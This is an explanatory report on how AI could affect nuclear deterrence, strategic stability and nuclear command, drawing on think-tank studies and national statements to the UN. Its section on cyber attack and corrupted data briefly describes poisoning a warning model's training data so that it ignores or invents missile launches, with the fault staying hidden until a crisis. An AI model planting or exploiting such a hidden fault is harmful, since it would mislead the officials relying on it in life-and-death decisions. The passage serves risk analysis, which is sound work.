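# What nuclear and non-nuclear states agree on about AI's effects on nuclear deterrence and strategic stability

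## What do nuclear deterrence, strategic stability and nuclear command mean?

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nine states rely on their own nuclear weapons for this, and about thirty others rely on an ally's. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024), all nine have shown interest in bringing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces. Some of that AI could help detect an attack or advise a leader who has minutes to respond to one. Governments with and without nuclear weapons have publicly expressed worries, in much the same words, about less time to decide, misleading information and unintended escalation. These worries rest on older ideas about how nuclear weapons prevent war and how they might cause one.

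### Deterrence and the second strike

A threat of retaliation deters only if the attacker believes it could not prevent the retaliation. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the aim as making sure that any aggressor faces "an unacceptable retaliatory cost". Suppose a state has 100 missile launchers and its rival can find and destroy 90 of them in a surprise attack. The remaining ten could still fire nuclear missiles at the rival's cities, and hardly any government would accept that. If the rival can find and destroy all 100, the deterrent is gone. Deterrence therefore depends on how many weapons would survive an attack. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack a second-strike capability.

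States protect that capability mostly by concealment. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, lists submerged submarines and mobile missile launchers as its most survivable elements in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Missiles in fixed silos cannot be hidden, so a government that fears losing them can plan to fire them while the enemy's warheads are still in the air, a posture called launch on warning. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, note that the United States keeps this option, that outside observers ascribe a similar posture to Russia, and that Washington suspects China of moving towards one. Launching on warning saves the missiles but leaves leaders less time to decide. An intercontinental missile can arrive in under thirty minutes,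 and a leader who means to launch before it lands has to act on sensor data, before anything has exploded.

### The two parts of strategic stability

Su and colleagues use the definition of strategic stability given by Edward Warner, a US defence official who took part in the New START arms talks with Russia. The definition has two parts. Crisis stability is the absence of any incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Arms race stability is the absence of any incentive to build up a nuclear force.

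Crisis stability can fail even when neither side wants war. The economist Thomas Schelling set out the mechanism in 1960. If a first strike would destroy much of the other side's arsenal, each side has to wonder whether the other is about to launch one, and the fear of an attack becomes a reason to attack. A little arithmetic shows how this works. Let p be the probability, in a leader's mind, that the enemy is about to strike. Let A be the damage the leader's country would suffer if it struck first and then took whatever retaliation the enemy could still manage. Let B be the damage if the enemy struck first. If waiting costs nothing when no attack comes, striking looks better than waiting once

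p × B > A, or in other words once p > A / B.

When both arsenals can survive an attack, striking first barely reduces the damage a country suffers, so a leader would have to be almost certain of an attack before striking made sense. If a first strike would cut the damage to a fifth, the leader need only think the chance of an attack is just over 20 per cent. Real leaders do not compute this, and the formula leaves out panic, bad advice and horror at killing millions of people. But it helps distinguish two ways a new technology could do harm. The technology could make weapons easier to destroy, which would make a first strike more effective at limiting damage, or it could mislead a leader about how likely an attack is.

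Arms race stability concerns whether states have reason to build more weapons in peacetime. A state that doubts its nuclear forces would survive a first strike may dig more silos or buy more mobile launchers, and its rival may respond in kind. A step that improves crisis stability can therefore weaken arms race stability. New mobile launchers make a first strike on their owner less tempting in a crisis, but they may also lead the rival to build more weapons.

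Not every government uses "strategic stability" in this way. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) treats Warner's definition as one of the narrowest, close to that in a joint Soviet-US statement. Russian officials have at times used the term to cover missile defence and imbalances in conventional forces, and some Chinese scholars have doubted that it fits two powers with very unequal arsenals. The meaning of deterrence also varies. Zatsepina's *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2026) traces a Russian concept of "strategic deterrence" that operates continuously in peace and war and combines military and non-military pressure. Zatsepina argues that AI systems built on such different assumptions could lead each side to misread the other, but bases this on doctrine rather than evidence about Russia's actual systems. Two governments can therefore both warn that AI threatens strategic stability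 and mean different things.

### The chain of nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, procedures, sensors and communication links a state uses to oversee its nuclear weapons, order their use and carry out the order. The American system is the best documented. Cortino and Murphy say it has over 250 components, many of them decades old. It must ensure that a presidential order always gets through and that no weapon ever detonates without one, which are hard demands to reconcile.

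In a missile attack, the chain would run roughly as follows. Satellites detect the heat of a launch within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars, in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain, then track the missile through the middle of its flight, and staff at the command centres compare the data. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) explains that at least two independent sensor systems must detect an attack before the American system issues an alert, so one faulty instrument should not be able to trigger an alert alone. If the threat looks real, a conference links the President with senior advisers, who assess the attack and go through the options, but the President alone decides. An authenticated emergency message then carries the order to the forces over land lines, satellites, relay aircraft and very-low-frequency transmitters, whose signals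 penetrate seawater and reach submarines.

Other states have different systems. China's is simpler and has less Cold War hardware to refit. In India, only a political council under the prime minister can authorise nuclear use, while Pakistan's prime minister leads its National Command Authority. States keep details of all these systems secret, and Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they had to infer parts of even the American system from open sources.

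### Where AI comes in

Computers have been part of this chain since the late 1950s, and "AI" covers very different kinds of software within it. In rule-based AI, programmers write the rules and the machine applies them. According to SIPRI, both superpowers used it in NC3 during the Cold War. Early-warning computers still use it to recognise a missile launch and calculate its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for checking. Rule-based software is predictable, and an engineer can find out why it produced an alarm, but it performs poorly in situations its rules do not cover.

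Machine learning software finds statistical patterns in large sets of examples and applies them to new data, instead of following hand-written rules. It is good at telling things apart in images, radar returns and sound, so many of its proposed nuclear uses involve detection, such as separating warheads from decoys or finding a mobile launcher in satellite pictures. Its reliability depends on the examples it learns from, and past nuclear crises provide few. Engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer.

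Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are machine-learning systems that produce and analyse text. They would be used later in the chain, where staff summarise intelligence, draft options and prepare advice. They could also affect a nuclear decision even if no one installs them in NC3. Shanahan describes how an analyst might use one for a non-nuclear task, and how its output could then become part of a broader assessment and later of nuclear planning, perhaps without a label showing its source.

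The table follows the American chain link by link, drawing on Saltini and colleagues and on SIPRI.

| Link | Automation already in use | AI that officials or analysts propose or expect |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Rules that recognise launches and compute trajectories | Machine learning to tell warheads from decoys and spot unusual activity |
| Assessment | Algorithms that merge sensor data and characterise the threat | Faster merging of more kinds of data, with fewer false alarms |
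| Advice | Software that displays options and their consequences | Recommended courses of action; strike options that change as intelligence arrives |
| Decision | None | None: US commanders reserve the final judgement for humans |
| Transmission | Software that composes the order once a human has decided | Routing of messages around damage and interference |

It is hard to establish how much of the right-hand column already exists. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear operations, called AI "central" to the modernisation of NC3. That July, Saltini and colleagues concluded that the integration of cutting-edge AI was very probably under way, based on such statements and on projects that OpenAI and Anthropic had begun with US nuclear weapons laboratories. Two months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence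 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures. The laboratory projects are weak evidence, because the laboratories do research rather than run command systems. Cotton's testimony is stronger evidence, but it concerns data processing and decision support. Whether that counts as putting AI "directly" into NC3 depends on what one includes in the system.

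A "human in the loop" system cannot act until a person approves, while a "human on the loop" system acts by itself unless a supervising person stops it. Many governments endorse human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but they differ on how many steps in the command chain this principle covers.

### The states and the forums

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, has 191 parties. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the treaty, though Israel has never confirmed that it has them. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. These nine are the nuclear-armed states.

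Every other country is a non-nuclear state, but these states disagree about nuclear deterrence. Umbrella states are non-nuclear states that depend on an ally's nuclear weapons for their defence. They include most members of NATO as well as Japan, South Korea and Australia, and their governments have a stake in deterrence working. Many other non-nuclear states regard reliance on nuclear deterrence as dangerous. Many of these have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which has been in force since 2021 and bans nuclear weapons outright for its members. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

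The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament and international security, is one of three forums that recur in the diplomacy on AI and nuclear weapons. All 193 UN members sit on it, with one vote each. A draft resolution needs a simple majority to pass the committee. It then goes to the full Assembly, where the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for recommendations on peace and security. Abstentions do not count as votes in either body. No state has a veto, but the resolutions are not legally binding.

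The parties to the NPT normally hold a review conference every five years, which adopts documents by consensus, meaning that no party objects. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without adopting a document, the third failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the conference president concluded that there was no consensus and never put the final draft forward, citing a sentence about Iran as a very important reason.

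Agreement comes more easily at TPNW meetings, which bring together states that have already renounced nuclear weapons, with outsiders attending as observers. The treaty's first review conference produced a joint declaration in early December 2026, as Nippon.com reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). But the parties postponed a decision on an international trust fund for communities harmed by nuclear testing, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

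These rules affect what can be inferred from a result. A recorded vote in the General Assembly produces a text and a list of the states that opposed it, and a resolution can pass by a wide margin even if the states whose weapons it concerns vote against it. Under consensus, a text is adopted only if no party blocks it. The Assembly can also adopt resolutions by consensus, without a vote, when no state requests one. The failure of an NPT conference is poor evidence that the parties disagreed about everything in the draft, because a dispute over one passage can block the whole text.

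Votes and failed drafts mix two questions that are better kept separate. The first is how AI affects deterrence and stability, which is a matter of fact and forecast, such as whether a particular use leaves a leader less time to decide or makes submarines easier to find. The second is the policy question of what states should be obliged to do about those effects. A government can accept that AI in early warning is dangerous and still vote against a resolution on the subject because the text would constrain its own forces or because it does not want the General Assembly setting rules for NC3.

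## How could AI change nuclear deterrence and strategic stability?

AI could change how much damage an attacker would avoid by striking first, how likely a leader thinks an enemy attack is, and how long the leader has to think. It could raise or lower the first two. Very little of this has happened yet in a form that outsiders can observe. According to The News International's *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026), SIPRI's 2026 yearbook describes AI's present role in nuclear command as support work such as maintenance and monitoring. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon until 2024, reviews the arguments over whether AI would cause instability and finds too little evidence to settle them.

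Researchers group the arguments in different ways. Su and colleagues, writing for SIPRI, distinguish three dimensions: AI inside NC3, the nuclear balance (including whether a second strike stays credible), and non-nuclear weapons that AI makes strategically important. In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, Sethi (2026), a nuclear specialist at a New Delhi think tank, names four pathways to instability: threats to second-strike forces, threats to NC3, shorter decision times, and inflated beliefs about a rival's ability to win. She does not list ordinary false alarms separately. Su and colleagues treat beliefs about a rival's technology as part of the nuclear balance.

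| Causal route | Su and colleagues' dimension | Sethi's pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and decision support | NC3 | Shorter decision times |
| Finding and destroying nuclear forces | Nuclear balance | Threats to second-strike forces |
| Faster conventional war | Non-nuclear weapons | Shorter decision times |
| Cyber attack and corrupted data | NC3 and non-nuclear weapons | Threats to NC3 |
| Beliefs about a rival's AI | Nuclear balance | Inflated beliefs about winning |

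### Warning and decision support

Warning software can report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative). Making the software more sensitive reduces false negatives but produces more false positives unless the data also improve. Su and colleagues point out that fear of missing a stealthy or very fast strike can lead a state to automate more.

Because nuclear attacks are so rare, even an accurate system would raise mostly false alarms. Here is an illustrative calculation with invented numbers. Suppose that each time the system checks, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attack is under way. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the checks when there is none. In a million checks there would be 100 attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm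 would therefore be real only about 9 per cent of the time:

P(attack given alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

If AI cut false alarms tenfold without missing any more attacks, the million checks would produce 99 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about half of the alarms would be real.

That improvement could even make a mistaken launch more likely. A leader might be willing to launch on any alarm with more than a 20 per cent chance of being real. This leader would always wait for more evidence with the older system, whose alarms don't pass that threshold, but would launch on an alarm from the better system, even though half of its alarms are false. Fewer false alarms make a country safer only if the people who receive the alarms keep seeking other evidence.

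The American rule that two independent sensor systems must report an attack is a stronger remedy. If both had the original error rates and their errors were unrelated, they would raise a joint false alarm about once in a million checks, and about 99 per cent of joint alarms would be real. But if one in ten of the first system's false alarms coincided with one from the second, only about 50 per cent of joint alarms would be real. AI could link the two systems' errors in this way. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train warning algorithms on simulated data, and two systems trained on the same simulations might share blind spots.

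The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a leader in a crisis puts that chance at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, an alarm from the original single system looks about 91 per cent likely to be real. If the true chance is still 1 in 10,000, the leader will find the alarms convincing even though nine in ten are still false.

People are supposed to catch such errors, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a satellite alarm to be false. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, makes people less likely to do so. If a military trusts its software, it may cut the number of watch officers, or the officers may stop checking.

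The same tendency affects software that advises rather than warns. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) separates systems that describe a situation, systems that predict what will happen and systems that recommend an action. It argues that AI is much weaker at predicting whether a rival government will back down, which requires inferring intentions from behaviour, than at predicting where a ballistic missile will land, which is a matter of physics. Software that only describes can still mislead, because its wording and emphasis affect what a commander concludes. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* cautions that the options software generates under time pressure may leave out the unusual, improvised solution that could end a crisis.

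The danger of a bad assessment depends on how easily a state can act on it. SIPRI's escalation paper notes that Russia and the United States can launch within minutes, while China and India usually store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. Fitting warheads to missiles takes time, during which someone may discover the mistake. The paper also favours requiring several people to approve any nuclear use, a check that is weaker where one leader alone decides.

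It is hard to say whether AI would give leaders more or less time to decide. Faster data processing would give them a clear picture earlier, leaving more of a missile's flight time to think, though governments and their staffs would still decide whether to use that time for deliberation. Sethi argues that faster processing also speeds up a conflict, because each side feels pressure to decide before the other does. She contrasts this with the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy chose a naval blockade partly because it gave both governments time to find a political solution.

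### Finding and destroying nuclear forces

Satellites, drones and undersea sensors collect far more data than human analysts can examine. AI could combine the data, pick out a missile launcher or a submarine and predict where it will go next. Commanders could then strike it with accurate nuclear or conventional weapons before it moves. If this worked against nearly all of a rival's forces, the rival could no longer count on being able to retaliate with a second strike. Horowitz says such a surveillance network might include, for example, drones that watch mobile launchers continuously and sensors placed in advance where submarines have to pass, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

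A second illustrative calculation shows how much would have to work. A state has ten mobile launchers, and an attack destroys each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65 per cent.

If better tracking raises the probability of destroying each launcher to 0.99, the chance that at least one of ten survives falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10 per cent. A small gain against each launcher therefore removes most of the state's chance of retaliating. With 100 launchers, the chance that at least one survives is about 63 per cent even at 0.99. This fits SIPRI's judgement that large and varied arsenals will probably stay fairly secure, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

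Independence is a strong assumption, because the strikes would share satellites, software and communication links. In the extreme case, one data feed guides all ten strikes and works nine times in ten. Each launcher still has a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, but all ten are lost or survive together. The chance that at least one survives drops from 65 to 10 per cent. The attacker is far more likely to destroy every launcher, but if the attack fails, it faces ten launchers instead of one or two.

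Shared failures can also make an attacker overconfident. Suppose exercises suggest a 0.99 probability of destroying each launcher, but planners have overlooked a one-in-five chance that the defender can fool the tracking software, perhaps with decoys. If the defender can, the probability drops to 0.5 per launcher. The true chance that at least one launcher survives is then about 28 per cent, nearly three times what the planners believe. Exercises cannot easily reveal a weakness that the defender is keeping secret for use in a war.

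The two governments have reason to read these figures differently. A 10 per cent chance of losing a city would deter almost any attacker. Sethi argues roughly this in explaining why deterrence survives, since no state can be sure that a first strike would completely disarm its opponent and prevent retaliation. For the defender, though, the same figure means a 90 per cent chance of losing every weapon it could retaliate with. It may disperse its launchers, raise their alert level or adopt launch on warning, even if the rival has no intention of attacking. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the closer a state moves to hair-trigger alert, the more seriously it has to take ambiguous signs of an attack. The defender's fear of losing its launchers therefore also makes false alarms more dangerous.

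It is unclear whether AI can bring about a change from 0.9 to 0.99. Horowitz points out that after an attacker locates a launcher, the information still has to reach a weapon, and the launcher may have moved by the time the weapon arrives. The attacker would have to find and hit every launcher at the same moment, across a large country, against people trying to hide them. If messages get through 95 per cent of the time and weapons hit 95 per cent of the time, then even with perfect finding and tracking, the chance of destroying each launcher is only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9, so better surveillance alone would not be enough to reach 0.99.

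Submarines are even harder to track. Small underwater drones have little power, and seawater limits their communication, so Horowitz doubts that they could follow submarines in real time. Monitoring even the known chokepoints would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve along with AI. But Horowitz says the risk would grow if these technologies advanced faster than most experts expect.

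Defenders can use AI too. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes analyst Edward Geist's argument that AI may help deception more than detection, acting as a "fog of war machine" that leaves an attacker unsure which targets are real. This works best if both sides have comparable AI. Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large lead by one side could change the outcome. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI predicts that if very advanced AI did threaten deterrence, states would take high-risk steps to keep their ability to strike.

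One such step is to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Sethi cites Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone intended to evade American defences, as a countermeasure. Horowitz sees a case for uncrewed platforms for states with few nuclear weapons, because a vehicle that stays at sea or in the air for months is harder to catch at its base. Uncrewed platforms weaken human control, however, so people would have less chance to stop a mistake. According to experiments cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), automation may also make a threat more believable, because it leaves people less room to hold back.

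### Faster conventional war

AI in conventional forces can affect nuclear decisions because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, which strategists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites are used to detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads. If AI helps a military find and hit targets faster, that military may strike a shared satellite, radar or launcher to weaken its opponent's conventional forces, and the opponent may conclude that the strike was meant to disable its nuclear forces.

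The pace of such a war is itself dangerous, because leaders who fear losing within hours, or dying in an early strike, may decide in advance to let subordinates launch nuclear weapons, or to launch on warning of an attack. Horowitz argues that AI may not change much here, because nuclear war plans already assume that the conventional war has gone badly and that time is short, so even a rapid defeat need not undermine deterrence. Horowitz acknowledges that this argument is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because a conventional attack could then damage nuclear command.

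The war between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows how little time a state can have to assess an incoming missile. Su and colleagues report that India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and that one strike hit an air base in Rawalpindi near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The Arms Control Association counts this war as an example of an AI-enabled attack on nuclear-related infrastructure. But the base's location does not show that India meant to threaten nuclear command, and the missile's speed and the short distance explain the lack of time better than its guidance does. AI could make missiles more accurate, which could make states more willing to fire at such targets.

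In 2024 and 2025, Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used AI-guided drones to damage Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A conventional attack on nuclear forces can therefore pass without nuclear escalation, though one war is limited evidence. Ukraine also could not have followed up with a nuclear strike, so Russia had less to fear than it would have from the same attack by a nuclear-armed state.

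### Cyber attack and corrupted data

A cyber attack on NC3 could block a genuine order or let a false one through. Sethi's main example is a quantum computer breaking the encryption that protects launch codes. Quantum computing is not AI, but any tool that let outsiders read or forge messages would have the same effect. Su and colleagues say AI strengthens cyber operations meant to disable missiles before launch. A state that fears such an operation has a reason to launch its missiles while they still work.

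Machine learning also gives attackers a new target in a model's training data. An attacker who alters this data could train a warning model to ignore a certain kind of missile or report one that isn't there, and the fault could stay hidden until a crisis. An attacker could also feed false signals to a sound model while it is in use, or extract sensitive information from it, such as the locations of key military sites.

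Even spying on a command network can be dangerous, because a government that discovers an intruder may not be able to tell whether the intruder wants information or is preparing to shut the network down. In a dialogue that Su and colleagues cite, Chinese and American experts identified this problem and two others: an attack on a system with both civilian and military uses may accidentally affect nuclear operations, and a third party may attack to start a conflict between two nuclear-armed states.

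False information can also reach leaders without passing through NC3. AI-generated videos circulated widely during the 2025 war between India and Pakistan, and Sethi imagines a fake video in which a national leader makes a nuclear threat. A government with working sensors could check whether an attack was under way. But the video could still convince its leaders that an attack was likely, and a false alarm on the same day would then look far more credible.

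### Beliefs about a rival's AI

If the owner of the ten launchers comes to believe that its rival can destroy each one with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, it will think its chance of keeping at least one has dropped from 65 per cent to under 10 per cent, even if the launchers are exactly as hard to find as before. The rival's software is secret and the owner cannot measure the true figure short of a war, so a boast, a leak or a successful exercise might be enough to change its mind. Sethi quotes a 2018 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which warns that AI may be destabilising because it "works just well enough to feed uncertainty".

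A government that overrates its rival's AI may plan to use its weapons early, before it loses them, while one that overrates its own AI may think it can win. Sethi's fourth pathway covers both errors, and she expects states that lag behind in AI to threaten early nuclear use to compensate. Errors can also make states more cautious than they need to be, for example when an attacker overrates the defender's ability to hide its missiles.

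AI may affect arms races sooner than it affects crises, because a state can build weapons in response to a technology before anyone has shown that it works. In 2024 a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argued for new mobile land-based missiles because AI, quantum computing and better sensors might expose American submarines. This was one author's proposal, not government policy, and Horowitz doubts the threat it describes. SIPRI's escalation paper says China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to worry about advanced American conventional weapons, which it says will probably become more autonomous.

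### The case that AI makes deterrence safer

Officers in these jobs already make mistakes because they are tired, angry, confused or undertrained. A well-tested algorithm could serve as another independent check on a warning. The calculation for two sensors shows how valuable such a check can be when its errors are unrelated to those of the other checks. Recognising a launch or a false alarm sooner would give leaders more time for slow, deliberate thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2, instead of quick judgements under pressure. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) argues that well-designed AI could also make second-strike forces more resilient. A government that expects to recognise a real attack, and expects its forces to survive it, has little need to launch on warning.

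Chinese scholars have made related arguments. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) summarises a 2018 Tsinghua University report, which argued that better reconnaissance can give decision makers more credible information when rivals do not trust each other. It also suggested that AI could help inspectors monitor nuclear facilities during disarmament, and that a state worried about its missiles could strengthen its silos. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University argued that AI could strengthen arms control agreements by making nuclear arsenals easier to check.

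Horowitz adds that AI's known faults are a reason to expect armed forces to be cautious with it. Militaries want their weapons to work and test them heavily, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Pessimistic arguments often assume instead that armed forces will install unreliable software in their most dangerous systems.

The case that AI could stabilise deterrence is weaker because states can use the same data for reassurance and targeting. A satellite network that confirms a rival's launchers are still in their garrisons also shows where to aim. States can agree to limit what inspectors see and when, but their own reconnaissance has no such limits.

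The gains from better warning also depend on whether people's trust in the software roughly matches its performance. Horowitz expects users to trust a new technology too much at first, when automation bias is worst. After accidents and disappointments, they trust it too little and may ignore a good system that could have exposed a false warning. Trust comes to match performance only with experience. A little too much doubt may be useful in missile warning, since it keeps people checking.

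### Which states would accept the risk?

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to use AI dangerously will depend above all on its confidence in its second strike. Automated warning and uncrewed nuclear platforms offer speed and endurance but are somewhat less reliable. If a state is sure its forces would survive an attack, it gains little from reacting in seconds and has no reason to accept the lower reliability. But a state that could lose its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war may prefer a risky system to an arsenal it can't use. Horowitz therefore thinks that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted by automation than the United States. Autocratic governments may also want automation because it would reduce their dependence on officers who might disobey.

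The launcher example supports the direction of this argument. If an attack destroys each launcher with probability 0.99, a state with 100 launchers still has about a 63 per cent chance of keeping at least one, while one with ten has less than a 10 per cent chance. The state with the smaller force therefore has much more to gain from firing quickly. But the example also shows that a state's confidence can change. Horowitz means the confidence a state would have independently of AI, but a rival's AI might raise the probability from 0.9 to 0.99, or make the state believe that it had. A state could feel secure when it decides to keep people in charge of its warning system, and later change its mind.

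Existing nuclear postures only partly fit the argument that confidence in a second strike makes governments more patient. According to Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026), between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert on ballistic missiles in January 2026, nearly all of them Russian or American. Russia and the United States have the largest arsenals, yet both accept some risk of a mistaken launch so that they can launch quickly. High alert is not the same as AI, and it partly reflects a wish to protect missiles in fixed silos, but it shows that a large arsenal does not always make a government patient. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its perceived conventional weakness, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. If this plausible explanation is right, confidence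 in a second strike is not the only thing that matters.

The argument also applies only to the AI a state puts into its own nuclear forces. A government with a secure deterrent could keep its own warning system under close human supervision and still use AI to track other countries' weapons. Su and colleagues report that in December 2023 the United States, Britain and Australia tested algorithms that process sonar data to help track Chinese submarines. If such work made China less sure of its second-strike capability, Horowitz's reasoning implies that China would have more reason to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces.

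## What have nuclear-armed states said about AI's effects?

Nuclear-armed governments have said a lot publicly about AI in war but rather little about AI and nuclear deterrence. The fullest collection of their views is *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), a report by the United Nations Secretary-General that contains the replies governments sent by 11 April 2025. It includes replies from China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom, but none from the United States or North Korea. Of the seven that replied, only Pakistan explained how AI might upset nuclear deterrence. Those that left out nuclear weapons were not necessarily avoiding the subject, because the General Assembly had asked about military AI in general, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons.

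Official statements mix admissions of risk, claims of benefit and complaints about rivals, sometimes in one paragraph, and these deserve different weight. A government that is buying military AI has some reason not to admit that the technology can mislead commanders, but no such reason to avoid hinting that a rival's AI is dangerous. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons need not include any claim about AI's effects, and several governments have made one without such a claim.

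### Pakistan and India

Pakistan wrote that deterrence relies on human rationality, perception and political decisions. AI in nuclear command could remove or weaken these human factors, making automated or accidental escalation more likely. Pakistan also mentioned every route by which researchers think AI could cause instability. Faulty or tampered early-warning software could start a conflict. Commanders may trust a machine's recommendation over their own caution, and war at "machine speed" leaves less time for diplomacy. Where conventional and nuclear forces are entangled, AI in the conventional forces can make a war harder to limit. AI-assisted surveillance can give "a false sense of confidence" to a state considering a first strike on its opponent's nuclear forces.

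That last remark is the most specific thing any nuclear-armed state told the UN about second-strike capability. Pakistan said an attacker might wrongly think the surveillance would work.

Pakistan's argument may be right, but it has an obvious interest in making it. Its arsenal is small and its main rival has much larger conventional forces, so nearly all these dangers look worse for Pakistan than for India. Pakistan described threats to itself and told the UN nothing about how it uses or might use AI in its own nuclear forces. It acknowledged few benefits of military AI beyond "operational efficiencies."

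In a reply of about a page, India acknowledged "ethical, legal and security challenges" without specifying them, and said that current wars had shown both the risks and the opportunities of military AI. It singled out one benefit, better compliance with the laws of war. It did not mention nuclear weapons, escalation or decision time. India warned against stigmatising the technology and wanted any regulation to address uses of AI rather than its components.

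Both governments replied in the first days of April 2025, about a month before they went to war with each other, so neither reply reflects the war.

### The United Kingdom and France

Among the five nuclear-weapon states, Britain gave the UN the longest account of what could go wrong. It expects AI to "compress decision times dramatically" in a conflict and to "tax the limits of human understanding". It warns that operators may place too much trust in an algorithm whose assumptions they don't understand, and that opponents may poison data and so distort military decisions in a crisis. Unlike most other governments, Britain also warns that AI-driven operations can be opaque or unpredictable to an adversary. This makes it harder to judge the other side's intentions and may lead to "misunderstanding, miscalculation and unintended escalation".

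Britain did not apply this worry to missile warning or to nuclear forces. It mentioned nuclear weapons in its reply when promising to keep them under human political control, and the section on risks covers military AI in general. The admission may also be easier for Britain than for some other states. All British nuclear weapons are on submarines, so a prime minister has no silos to lose and little reason to launch quickly.

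Britain also claimed that AI would have large benefits. It said AI would sort more data from more sources, faster, give planners a more accurate picture, and help inspectors check compliance with arms control and peace agreements. It also said AI might deter some hostile acts below the threshold of war by making it easier to detect them and establish who committed them. This deterrence would rely on the threat of exposure, not nuclear retaliation, but the claim shows that Britain does not see AI only as a threat to deterrence.

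France's shorter reply said that AI "in the wrong hands" can worsen risks to international stability, and listed escalation, an arms race, proliferation to non-state actors, information operations and cyber attacks. It also mentioned bias and results that people cannot explain. France described the benefits more concretely, using examples of systems its own forces use or are developing. One is Oreille d'or ("golden ear"), which sifts huge quantities of underwater and other acoustic data so that operators can concentrate on the signals that matter. France presented this as help for personnel. Software of this general type also worries states that hide their deterrent at sea, as China does in part and France does for the most part, but France did not make that connection. It added that AI could help detect clandestine launches and changes at weapons factories.

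### The United States

The UN report contains no American reply, so the US view has to be pieced together from scattered documents, which are much clearer about AI's benefits than its dangers. General Cotton of Strategic Command has said that AI could automate data collection, streamline processing and speed up data sharing with allies, according to War on the Rocks. The Pentagon calls the overall aim "decision advantage", which the Arms Control Association describes as processing more information more quickly in a crisis or a war. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the five nuclear-weapon states, concludes that all of them value AI in NC3 for situational awareness, early detection of threats and decision support, even though their doctrines and military cultures differ.

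A commander gains an advantage by deciding sooner or better than the opponent, and Sethi expects this competitive pressure to speed up a conflict. The same property of AI can therefore appear as a benefit in an American document and as a danger in a British or Pakistani one.

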